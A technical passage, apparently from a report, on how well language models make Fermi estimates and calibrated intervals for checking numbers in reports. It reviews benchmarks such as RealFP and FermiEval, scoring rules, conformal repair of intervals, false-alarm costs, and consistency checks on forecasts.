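The usual test is RealFP, a set of 928 Fermi problems that Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, collected from websites, quizzes and science olympiads. They set aside 558 for testing. Each problem comes with a reference answer and a short program that produces it. For the water that a school uses in a week, the program multiplies 516 students by 18 litres a day by 7 days and gets 65,016 litres. An answer's score depends on its log error:

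score = 1 − |log error| / 3, or 0 if that is negative

An exact answer scores 1. An answer off by a factor of 2 scores 0.90, one off by a factor of 10 scores 0.67, and one off by a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0.

The results from 2021 are now mainly of historical interest. Kalyan and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, on problems of this kind. Given only the question, it scored between 0.11 and 0.13, though another version of *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* puts the best result at 0.21. Answering "1,000" to every question scored 0.22, and a simple regression model scored 0.32. T5 made some basic mistakes. When asked how many punctuation marks a book contains, it divided 5,000 sentences by 0.005 marks instead of multiplying them by 3, and got a million instead of 15,000. The scale is lenient enough that this answer still scored 0.39.

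By 2025 chatbots scored well above these baselines. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, which scored between 0.398 and 0.500. The models did better on short, clearly worded questions than on ones with many specific details.

*REALFP* (Sentinel, 2026) reports a May 2026 rerun of 557 of the test questions on a model it describes only as "a frontier LLM". The average score was 0.606 and the median 0.737. The answer to the Grand Canyon question, which isn't part of RealFP, would have scored 0.74, so on half of the questions the model was about that far from the reference answer or further. The table gives the average score by the size of the reference answer, and the factor by which an answer with that score is off.

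| Size of the reference answer | Questions | Average score | Off by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 53 | 0.391 | 67 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 156 | 0.671 | 10 |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 146 | 0.659 | 11 |
| 1 million to 1 billion | 97 | 0.618 | 14 |
| Above 1 billion | 105 | 0.530 | 26 |

The model did worst on quantities below 1, such as the shares, rates and probabilities that are common in reports. Notation may be part of the reason. If the reference answer is 0.003 and a model writes 0.3, meaning 0.3%, the estimate is correct but loses two-thirds of the score. An answer that the scoring program can't use counts as zero.

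The number of steps made almost no difference to the scores. Questions whose reference solution has one or two steps averaged 0.608, and those with five or more averaged 0.602. If small independent errors in the factors were the main problem, scores should fall as the number of factors grows. The nearly equal scores suggest that most of the error comes from something else, such as a misread question, one badly wrong fact or a bad reference answer. The Grand Canyon estimate failed in this way.

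### When the reference answer is wrong

Some RealFP reference answers are wrong, so even a perfect estimator couldn't score 1. Kalyan and colleagues warned in 2021 that the facts and estimates in the set are not always accurate, and *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* drops two questions for that reason. Sentinel found cases where the model was right and the reference was wrong, including a physics question whose reference answer used the wrong formula. It asks its reviewers to attribute each low score to a mistake by the model, a bad reference answer, an ambiguous question, or an error in arithmetic or units.

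Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for such cases systematically by flagging questions on which their 15 models roughly agreed with each other but differed from the reference answer by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. They flagged 29 of 529 questions. The researchers could independently check the value for four of the 29, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

These 29 questions lower the ceiling only a little. Even if the reference were wrong on all of them, a perfect estimator would lose between half a point and a full point on each and still average about 0.95 to 0.97, far above 0.606. But the audit can't find smaller errors in the reference answers, or errors on questions where the models disagree, so the real ceiling is probably lower.

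### What smaller models get wrong

The newest results, from November 2026, cover cheaper models of the kind an organisation might run over thousands of figures. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers to the 529 questions from 15 models that anyone can download, with 3 to 73 billion parameters and no extended reasoning. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of the answers were within a factor of about 3 of the reference, and 30% to 63% were off by more than a factor of 100. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b, had a median error of a factor of 9. That is modestly worse than the factor of 6 for the frontier model in Sentinel's rerun, although the prompts differed.

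The estimates from all 15 models were skewed towards about a million. The models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. The trend line for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger models, implies that it would overestimate a quantity of 1,000 by a factor of about 9 and underestimate a quantity of a billion by a factor of about 18. World totals in dollars or tonnes are often in the billions, so a checker with this bias could wrongly flag correct totals as too large. It is unclear whether frontier models share this bias. The bias should cause larger errors between 1 and 1,000 than between a million and a billion, but the frontier model did slightly better in the lower range, so the bias is probably not the main cause of its errors.

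Telling a model how to split the problem helped somewhat. One prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning. Another told the model to list a short chain of factors with their units and to watch for dropped powers of ten. Across the six models tested with both prompts, the second reduced the average error by 0.20 orders of magnitude. It might have helped more if the models had worked out the factors before answering. Both prompts told them to write the answer first, so many of the estimates were probably direct guesses with an explanation added afterwards.

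In another version of the test, a group of five models did list their factors first, and a program multiplied them. This should have removed arithmetic mistakes, but the average error grew by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Supplying a list of constants, such as the world's population and the density of water, made the results even worse. Fortuna and Bertalanič blame the choice of factors, and conclude that a product of several wrong factors can be much further off than a single wrong guess. This fits the error arithmetic above, where splitting helps only if the checker knows the factors better than the total.

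The result means that a cheap model's list of factors needs as much scrutiny as its answer. One safeguard is to ask the model for a direct guess as well, and to recheck the factors if the guess is far from the calculated answer. The result doesn't count against using code to redo a report's calculation, because in that case the report supplies the inputs.

### Why asking again helps so little

It is tempting to treat several answers from the same model as several independent estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this by splitting the log error of each answer into three parts:

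log error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the further error shared by all of its answers to one question, and u is the error that varies from one answer to the next. Averaging N answers reduces only the error from u. If A is the variance of c across questions and B is the variance of u, the average squared error becomes μ² + A + B/N, which approaches μ² + A as N grows.

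For the typical model, A made up 90.6% of A + B. Calling this share ρ, the researchers worked out how many independent answers N repeats are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With N = 30 and ρ = 0.906, the result is 1.10, so thirty answers are worth barely more than one. Combining thirty answers reduced the average error by 1.7% for the typical model and by 5.4% at most. If the answers had shared no error, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

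Other ways of producing variety did little better. When models saw each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93% but the shared error stayed the same. Close agreement among estimates is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Making the models' output more random changed the error by about 1%. Combining five different models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with repeated answers from each, but the mixture was no better than the best of the five.

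The test that came closest to using a second route gave each member of a group a different method, such as comparing with a known quantity or working backwards from the units. The error fell by 4.6%, but this could be due to chance, because the result was not significant after the researchers corrected for having tried six changes to the prompts.

An earlier study seems to contradict all this. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup, and compared the median of 30 answers with a single answer produced without randomness. For Llama 3.1 70B, using the median reduced the average error from 6.55 to 0.49, lower than a human crowd's 0.57. For GPT-4, it reduced the error only from 1.04 to 1.00.

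Much of the difference comes from how Chuang and colleagues measured error. They divided the gap between the estimate and the true value by the true value, so an estimate ten times too high counts as 9 and one ten times too low counts as 0.9. A few wild overestimates can dominate an average of such errors, and taking the median removes them. The measure also favors low answers. Answering zero to every question would score 1.00, the same as GPT-4. Fortuna and Bertalanič put the same 15 questions to newer models and measured log errors instead. Thirty answers reduced the typical model's error by 2.1%, but gpt-oss-20b's error fell by 21.7%, so repetition can help when a model's answers to the same question vary widely.

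A checker can easily discard a stray answer by running the estimate three or four times, but this can't replace a second method that uses different facts. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test long reasoning or looking up a value for each factor. Looking up values seems more promising, because the Grand Canyon estimate needed only one correct fact, and a search for world concrete production would have supplied it.

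### Estimates written as programs

A reviewer could find the mistake in the Grand Canyon estimate because the model wrote its calculation as a short program, with the amount of concrete on its own line. The program was in Squiggle, a language for calculating with ranges. The code for the concrete, `to(2.5e9, 7e9)`, represents a spread of values between 2.5 and 7 billion, which the computer carries through to the answer. An estimate in ordinary prose may be just as accurate, but its steps are harder to check separately. *Enhancing Mathematical Modeling with LLMs*, an essay on automating such models, says that chatbots often give surprisingly good estimates without code, and uses those estimates as the baseline for judging coded ones.

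QURI, the non-profit that develops Squiggle, also offers Squiggle AI, which writes these programs from a question in plain English. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet at launch. The model writes a first version and fixes it until it runs. If the user asks for more, the model looks for failed tests and suspicious results, changes the estimates where needed, and improves the notes that explain each assumption. A run took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes, cost 10 to 35 cents, and usually produced 100 to 200 lines.

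In one of QURI's examples, the tool compares giving a billion dollars to the Against Malaria Foundation with spending it on restoring Notre-Dame. It estimates that the donation would add 8 million years of healthy life and the restoration 9,000. The central calculation is only 12 lines long, so a reader can quickly see what the tool assumed about tourism. In another example, the tool estimates that smoking gives a teenager $500 to $2,000 a year in "positive social capital". QURI calls this estimate clearly overconfident.

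QURI told users not to trust the tool's ranges or main assumptions, because they were often far too narrow and left out important considerations. Different runs on the same question often gave very different results, so QURI suggested generating two to four models and adjusting them by hand. The tool didn't search the web, so it could repeat a misremembered fact, as happened in the Grand Canyon estimate. QURI also had no quantitative measure of how good the estimates were, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most things. It recommended the tool for quick sanity checks and first drafts.

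Users' reports were mostly about speed. Ozzie Gooen of QURI, who used the tool more than anyone, needed 10 to 30 minutes for a model that had previously taken 2 to 3 hours. The roughly 20 people who attended QURI's workshops strongly preferred the tool to writing the code themselves. Thirty people outside the team had run it 168 times in the months before the launch post. One commenter on the post had enjoyed using it for cost-benefit analyses, and another was using it to improve estimates for research on charitable giving. A third wondered whether existing Python tools could do the same job without a special language.

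In a separate discussion, a sceptic who had found it hard to get convincing probabilities out of language models asked for examples of them improving Fermi estimates at all. Ozzie replied that much of the difficulty is in finding ways to set up the problem, and that models are very good at this. That is a fair point, but it only covers the structure of an estimate. The structure of the Grand Canyon estimate was fine, so a reviewer who uses such a tool should spend most of their time on the inputs.

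In February 2025, QURI held a competition with a $300 prize for the best Fermi estimate, and encouraged entrants to use AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the entries, with 40% of the marks for surprise and 20% each for relevance, robustness and the quality of the model. Nobody compared the estimates with true values, so the results provide little evidence about accuracy, and rewarding surprise may even favour mistakes. After QURI announced a winner, a participant found an error in how it had calculated the scores, and the prize went to a different entry once the error was corrected.

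## Deciding how large a gap should raise an alarm

Suppose a report gives a city's water use as 90 million cubic metres a year, and the checker estimates 30 million. The gap is a factor of three, or a log error of 0.48. The report's figure is almost certainly wrong if the checker's estimates are usually within 10% of the truth, but the gap means very little if they are often off by a factor of five. The checker therefore needs an interval as well as an estimate, and it flags a claim that falls outside the interval.

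Flagging numbers that fall outside the model's interval works only if its intervals are well calibrated. In the Grand Canyon example, the model's 90% interval did not contain the reference answer, so a checker using it would have flagged a report that had the right answer.

### Scoring an interval

Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, is the simplest measure of whether they are honest, but it is easy to cheat. A checker that answers "between zero and infinity" nine times and gives an absurd range the tenth time has 90% coverage, and its intervals are useless. The interval score prevents this by charging for width. For an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, and a true value of y, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it as:

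interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l, or + (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u

If y is inside the interval, the score is just the width. Lower is better.

A school competition asks how many pounds of ants there are on Earth if all the humans weigh about a trillion pounds, and the reference answer is 10¹¹. Suppose a checker gives 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ as its 90% interval. In powers of ten, the interval is 2 wide and the reference answer is 1 above its upper bound. Since α is 0.1, the penalty is 2/α × 1 = 20, and the interval score is 2 + 20 = 22. An interval of 10⁸ to 10¹² would have scored 4, with no penalty. If the checker had given the original interval with 99% confidence, the penalty would have been 200 and the score 202.

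A checker gets the best average score by reporting an interval that matches its own probability estimates. Raising the upper bound by a small amount d always adds d to the width, but reduces the penalty for a miss by (2/α) × d if the true value is still above the bound. These effects balance on average when the chance of a value above the bound is α/2, which is 5% for a 90% interval. The same reasoning applies to values below the lower bound. An interval that misses the true value causes a false alarm about a correct figure, while a wide interval lets errors through. The choice of α determines how heavily the score penalizes false alarms relative to missed errors.

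Some tests ask for a whole probability distribution instead of one interval, and score it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the probability that the checker gives to values of x or less. The other term is 0 below the true value and 1 from there on. The score therefore measures how far the checker's distribution is from one that puts all its probability on the true value. Suppose a checker spreads its probability evenly from 1 to 3 on a log10 scale (values from 10 to 1,000), and the true value is 10,000, which is 4 on that scale. The integral is 2/3 between 1 and 3 and another 1 between 3 and 4, for a score of 1.67. A checker that answered "100" with no range would score 2, because the CRPS of a single number is the size of its error.

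Bracher and colleagues show that a suitably weighted average of interval scores at many confidence levels approximates the CRPS. Both scores penalize a forecast more the further it is from the true value. This suits decisions such as how many hospital beds to prepare, where a small error does less harm than a large one.

### What 99% intervals contain

On FermiEval, a benchmark that Epstein and colleagues published in October 2025, models' 99% intervals contained the truth only about 65% of the time. They took Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a US school competition, and kept 500 for tuning and 500 for testing. Every answer is a whole power of ten. The models had to give two whole numbers, L and U, meaning that the answer lay between 10ᴸ and 10ᵁ with the requested probability.

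The three commercial models were small and cheap: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, identified as Grok-3-mini in the text but as a version of Grok 4 Fast in the results table. All were overconfident, and asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often their intervals contained the answer. For GPT-4o mini, the 90% intervals contained it 63% of the time, the 95% intervals 59% and the 99% intervals 64%.

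The answer key has at least one error: it gives 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny covers 2.85 square centimetres, so the answer is about 4 × 10¹⁴, some 40 times as many. A model that answered 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ with 99% confidence would have been right, but its answer would have counted as a miss and scored 201. Errors like this make the models look worse than they are, but they could explain the whole shortfall only if about a third of the key were wrong.

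Epstein and colleagues explain the flat coverage with what they call a perception tunnel. They suppose that a model has a full range of beliefs about the answer but sees only a slice of it each time it responds. The slice contains a share β of the total probability, its position varies at random, and the model treats it as the whole. A 99% interval then covers 99% of the slice, so:

actual coverage = β × (1 − α)

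If β is 0.65, coverage is 59% for 90% intervals, 62% for 95% and 64% for 99%. It can never exceed 65%, whatever confidence the user requests. (The paper's appendix divides by β at one point, which must be a misprint, since 0.99 divided by 0.65 is more than 1.)

The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to ask the same question many times and take a very low value from the lower bounds and a very high one from the upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the model's full range of beliefs if the theory is right, but they don't test the method. A 99% interval would take hundreds of answers to each question. The method also wouldn't help if the beliefs were wrong, as when a model has learned the figure for cement as the figure for concrete.

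A simpler explanation, which fits the results about as well, is that the models write nearly the same interval whatever percentage the prompt contains. Coverage would then not depend on that percentage, and with 500 questions the differences between 59%, 63% and 64% could be chance.

### Repairing the intervals

If a checker's intervals are consistently too narrow, its user can measure the shortfall on past figures and widen new intervals to match, a method called conformal prediction. Suppose an organisation knows the true values of 19 figures and wants intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time.

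It first has the checker give an interval for each of the 19, and records how far the true value lies outside, in powers of ten. A true value inside the interval gets a negative number, its distance from the nearer bound. The organisation then sorts the 19 numbers from smallest to largest and picks the one at position k:

k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

Here k is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th number is 1.5, the organisation extends every new interval by 1.5 powers of ten at each end, so 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ becomes 10⁶·⁵ to 10¹¹·⁵.

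This works if the new figure is no different in kind from the 19 old ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. When all 20 are ranked by how far out they are, the new figure is then equally likely to take any place, so it has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no further out than the old figure at position 18. It doesn't matter why the original intervals were too narrow, or which model produced them.

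The assumption fails if the new figures are harder than the old ones. An organisation that adjusts its checker on Science Olympiad questions has no guarantee for hospital budgets. The guarantee is also an average over all figures, so 90% coverage overall could mean 98% on familiar quantities and 70% on obscure ones. Higher coverage targets need more data. The formula requires at least 9 known figures for 90% intervals, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%, because with fewer, k is larger than n.

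On the FermiEval test questions, the adjustment brought all the models close to their stated coverage. In the results table, the three models' average interval score for 99% intervals fell from 292.68 to 118.84, which matches the 59.4% reduction given in the paper's text. The abstract gives 54%, which seems to describe only GPT-4o mini, whose score fell by that much, from 237.57 to 108.98. Scores improved less at lower confidence levels, by 25% for 90% intervals and 28% for 95% intervals.

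Even the repaired score is poor. An interval that spans four orders of magnitude and contains the answer scores 4, but the repaired 99% intervals averaged 119, so either they were extremely wide or their few misses were very large. The likely cause is a handful of questions with extreme answers, since answers in the set can range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰. If all 500 tuning questions went into the adjustment, k was 496, so the fifth-worst miss determined how much to widen every interval, including those for easy questions. Intervals widened that much have the right coverage but would hardly ever flag anything.

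Epstein and colleagues also tried a less demanding method that needs no known answers. It builds the interval from the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible first token of its reply. GPT-4o mini's coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% for targets of 90%, 95% and 99%, respectively. The interval score improved for the 95% and 99% intervals but got worse for the 90% interval, from 27.92 to 33.32. GPT-4o mini was the only one of the three models whose provider disclosed enough of these probabilities.

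### Newer models

Larger and newer models are still overconfident. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The researchers calculated the answers from survey data, so most don't appear in print. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned.

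This coverage is worse than in FermiEval, but the test is stricter, because a percentage has to be right to within a few points rather than to the nearest power of ten. Larger models had better coverage, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer reasoning made the intervals somewhat wider but didn't improve coverage overall.

In a small side experiment, web search made some models less accurate, raising Claude Sonnet's median error by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%. But a search could not have found most of the answers, so the experiment is weak evidence against looking up published inputs to a Fermi estimate, such as world cement output.

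Hobor and colleagues repaired the intervals with a version of conformal prediction that widens each interval in proportion to its original width, so questions the model was less sure about get a larger adjustment. This prevents a few extreme questions from setting the margin for all the others, as happened in FermiEval. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model and topic. The multipliers ranged from 2 to 5, and the formula applies them to the full original width on each side of the estimate. The new intervals are therefore 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals, not 2 to 5 times as the paper states. A 95% interval also needs at least 19 known answers per group, more than the minimum of 15 the paper recommends.

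The most recent study, *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models wrote code to estimate the size of an effect from synthetic data, such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect 39% of the time (46% for GPT-6 Astra). Coverage was 79% when the data were clean and 29% when they were noisiest, so the models allowed too little for measurement error.

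In 72% of the misses, the estimate was good, within 25% of the true effect, but the interval around it was too narrow. The typical interval in this group needed to be 2.7 times as wide. In nearly all the other misses, the estimate was inaccurate, and the interval would have needed to be about seven times as wide. These are statistical estimates from data, not Fermi estimates, so the proportions may not carry over. The Grand Canyon example missed because of an inaccurate estimate.

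Forecasts show the same shortfall, but a milder one. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), no model's 90% intervals reached 90% coverage, and the best reached 79.1%. Wider intervals also don't help much when they are centred on the wrong value. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to predict the performance of algorithms, and their ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the true ones. GPT-5's coverage was still only 15.4%, compared with 36.5% for random intervals.

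### Whether a model knows when it is unsure

A checker whose intervals are all too narrow by the same factor is easy to fix. It's much harder to fix one whose narrow intervals are no more accurate than its wide ones, because the reviewer can't use the width of an interval to judge which alarms to take seriously.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 178 statistics from three datasets: 43 on jobs, 61 on company finance and 74 on American adults' health. Most came from filtering the data on up to three randomly chosen conditions, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers. One example is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. Each model gave a probability distribution, which the researchers compared with an estimate based on a few records drawn at random from the same data.

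The models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates from five such records. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the five-record estimate on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 37% of the job statistics. It beat the thirty-record estimate on 38%, 51% and 9%, respectively. The finance result probably stayed the same because a few huge deals distort the average of even thirty companies. On the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), o4-mini matched the five-record estimate for finance, but was 17% worse for health and 2.4 times as bad for jobs.

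The models' confidence was only weakly linked to their accuracy overall, and the link depended on the subject. They were usually more accurate when they were more confident on health questions, but their confidence was not a reliable guide on finance and jobs. Changing the instructions, the randomness of the output or the way of asking made no important difference. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and the larger ones generally did better.

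Combining o4-mini's estimate with five real records was more accurate than using the records alone for about 70% of the statistics in each dataset. A reviewer who doubts a reported average salary might therefore benefit from looking up five actual salaries and giving them to the checker.

Two studies from 2026 instead measure how sure a model is of a single answer. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access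 and a minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. These figures don't measure calibration alone, because the Brier score also rewards getting more answers right.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. One set, LifeEval, is closer to a numerical check than the others. A model is given a person's sex and the age they have reached, guesses their age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The paper compares these answers with true probabilities calculated from US life tables. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Their average probability was 34.2% for a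 margin of one year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a margin of twenty years, when the true figure was 92.0%.

Neither study asks a model to choose an interval. LifeEval fixes the width in the question and asks the model only for the probability, which may be the better method. The five reasoning models in the study gave an average probability of 53.5% on LifeEval when the true average was 54.2%, while the other six gave an average of 66.5% when the true average was 52.8%. A checker could likewise estimate a figure and then state the probability that the true value is within a factor of three of its estimate. However, life expectancy is a familiar subject and the models may have seen the tables in training, so this method needs testing on the kinds of figures that reports contain.

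### What poor coverage costs

Suppose a checker examines 1,000 figures, of which 50 are wrong, and flags 40 of the 50, a recall of 80%. If its intervals really have 90% coverage, it also flags the 10% of correct figures that fall outside them, or 95 of 950. The reviewer gets 135 alarms, of which about 30% are real errors.

With 65% coverage, the checker flags about 332 correct figures, and only 11% of its alarms are real. If tracing a figure to its source takes ten minutes, the reviewer's work rises from 22 hours to 62. With the 43% coverage that Claude Opus 4.5 had on the survey questions, 7% of the alarms would be real. Reviewers may well stop reading the alarms once they find that nine in ten are false.

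The share of real alarms also depends on how many figures are wrong to begin with. The table keeps recall at 80%.

| Wrong figures in 1,000 | Errors caught | False alarms, 90% coverage | Real alarms | False alarms, 65% coverage | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 346 | 2% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 332 | 11% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 280 | 36% |

A rough check is least useful on a carefully edited report, where few figures are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, even a well-calibrated 90% interval produces mostly false alarms.

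Wider intervals reduce false alarms but let more wrong figures through. To see how many, suppose the checker's log errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of its estimates are within a factor of three. The table gives the chance that the checker flags a figure, for intervals with three levels of actual coverage.

| Actual coverage | Reach either side of the estimate | Correct figure | 10% too high | Twice too high | 10 times too high | 1,000 times too high |
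|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | factor of 2.9 | 35% | 35% | 43% | 86% | 100% |
| 90% | factor of 6.6 | 10% | 10% | 16% | 64% | 100% |
| 99% | factor of 19 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 28% | 100% |

Whatever interval is chosen, the checker flags a thousandfold error, like the one in the Cerrillos water figure, but it flags a 10% error no more often than it flags a correct figure.

The interval's width matters most for slipped decimals, and a real checker may catch fewer of them than the table suggests. The frontier model in Sentinel's rerun was off by a factor of 6 or more on half the questions. If its errors followed a bell curve on a log scale, a well-calibrated 90% interval would extend a factor of about 80 either side of the estimate and catch only 22% of slipped decimals. Some of the model's apparent errors came from bad reference answers, so it probably does somewhat better than these figures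 suggest.

### Choosing the threshold

The right width depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm. The next table uses the same 1,000 figures and the checker from the second table, and assumes that all 50 errors are slipped decimals. It measures harm in false alarms, so a value of 10 means a missed error does as much harm as ten false alarms.

| Actual coverage | False alarms | Missed errors | Total cost if a miss costs 2 | If it costs 10 | If it costs 50 |
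|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 332 | 7 | 346 | 402 | **682** |
| 90% | 95 | 18 | 131 | **275** | 995 |
| 99% | 10 | 36 | **82** | 370 | 1,810 |

The widest of the three intervals is best if a miss is less than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the narrowest is best if a miss is more than about 22 times as bad. If a miss is more than about 90 times as bad, tracing all 1,000 figures is better than using any of the intervals.

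For a single figure, the rule is to raise an alarm when the chance that the figure is wrong is greater than

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing an error is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, an alarm is justified when the chance of an error is above 1/11, or about 9%. A reviewer should therefore accept many false alarms for each real error, as long as missed errors are harmful enough and the reviewer does trace the flagged figures.

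All of this uses actual coverage, which a user can't learn by asking the model for a "90% interval". It is safer to collect past figures whose true values are known, run the checker on them, and record how far off its estimates were. The user can then try several widths on those records and keep the one with the lowest total loss from false alarms and misses. This is the conformal method with the target chosen to minimize that loss, and it has the same weakness, since the past figures have to resemble the new ones. They should include some that were wrong when first published, because otherwise the user can count false alarms but not misses.

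The threshold can vary within a document. The main conclusion of the black plastic study depended on the daily limit, so a narrow interval would have been justified there despite a few extra false alarms, while a figure mentioned only as background could have had a wide one. The interval can also be wider on one side than the other. A safety agency that worries more about understated exposures than overstated ones can flag a claim that is a third of its estimate and let one pass that is three times its estimate.

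## Checking a forecast

A checker can redo a forecast's arithmetic and check its units, but any rough estimate it makes for comparison is only another forecast. Before anyone knows the outcome, the checker can also compare the forecast with how often similar things have happened, project its growth rate forward to see when it would hit a known limit, and see whether it agrees with related forecasts.

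### How often similar things have happened

An event's base rate is the share of similar past cases in which it happened. Suppose a report gives an 80% chance that a company will file for a stock market listing within ten weeks, and the checker finds that 3 out of 20 similar companies did so, a base rate of 15%. With only 20 cases, the true rate could easily be twice that, but it is very unlikely to be near 80%, so the forecast needs an explanation of what makes this company different. A forecast of 25% would not need such an explanation.

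The answer depends on which cases count as similar. Companies that newspapers describe as considering a listing will go public less often than companies that have already hired banks, so the checker should choose the comparison group before seeing the forecast.

A very broad base rate can still show that a set of forecasts is skewed. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI forecasting programs (bots) compete with each other and with professional forecasters. According to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, 67% of the yes/no questions in the spring 2026 tournament resolved as No, about the same as on its main site. Answering 33% to every question would have earned a Brier score of 0.221, only a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50%, so this base rate is little help in checking a single forecast. But if a model's probabilities for 100 such questions average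 55%, they are probably too high as a group. Metaculus prompts its own bots to write down what will happen if nothing changes, and then to give a probability.

Base rates work badly when the pace of events is changing. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize) that year, and it did. A checker that relied on base rates would have approved that forecast.

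### Extending the growth until it meets a limit

Suppose someone forecasts that a company's revenue will start at $10 billion and grow tenfold every year for five years. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, and the table uses $110 trillion.

| Year | Revenue | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 0.01% |
| 1 | $100 billion | 0.09% |
| 2 | $1 trillion | 0.9% |
| 3 | $10 trillion | 9% |
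| 4 | $100 trillion | 91% |
| 5 | $1,000 trillion | 909% |

The checker can also calculate when the growth meets the limit:

years = log(limit / starting value) / log(yearly growth factor)

Here that is log(11,000) / log(10), or 4.04 years. The figure for world output doesn't need to be exact, because growth would reach a limit five times as high only 0.7 years later. A stricter limit is often more useful. A checker who doubts that one company could take in more than 1% of world output would expect the growth to slow after about two years.

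If a forecast gives only a start and an end value, the checker first has to calculate the annual growth factor, which is (end / start)^(1/years). For growth from $10 billion to $1,000 trillion over five years, the factor is 100,000^(1/5) = 10. This step is worth doing even when the end value looks acceptable, because the growth rate may still be implausible.

World output is only an approximate limit on revenue, because it counts just the value added at each stage of production, while revenue counts the full price of every sale. The revenues of all companies therefore add up to more than world output, but that doesn't make it plausible for a single company's revenue to be nine times world output. If the forecast assumes that AI will make the world economy much larger, world output would have to grow by about 55% a year even if this company were the entire economy. The forecaster should state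 and defend that much bigger claim.

### Forecasts that must agree with each other

If a report gives an event a 40% chance of happening by 2028 and a 30% chance by 2030, at least one number is wrong, because anything that happens by 2028 has also happened by 2030. A checker can tell this without knowing anything about the event. Similarly, a forecast of a country's solar output can't exceed the forecast of its total electricity output.

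When the forecaster is a model, the checker should ask for the two forecasts in separate sessions, since a model that sees its first answer can adjust the second to fit. A small independent benchmark from 2026 used separate sessions to ask six models how many species there are in bird genera, families and orders. A genus can't contain more species than its family, or a family more than its order, but some models gave estimates that contradicted this. With 54 questions per model, the test was too small to distinguish the largest models from each other.

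A small contradiction, such as giving 48% one day and 50% the next, doesn't mean a forecaster is broken. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure the size of a contradiction by treating the probabilities as betting prices and calculating how much a trader could earn from them without risk. In their market, a trader who moves a price from p to r earns ln(r/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, so any single trade loses money in one of the two cases.

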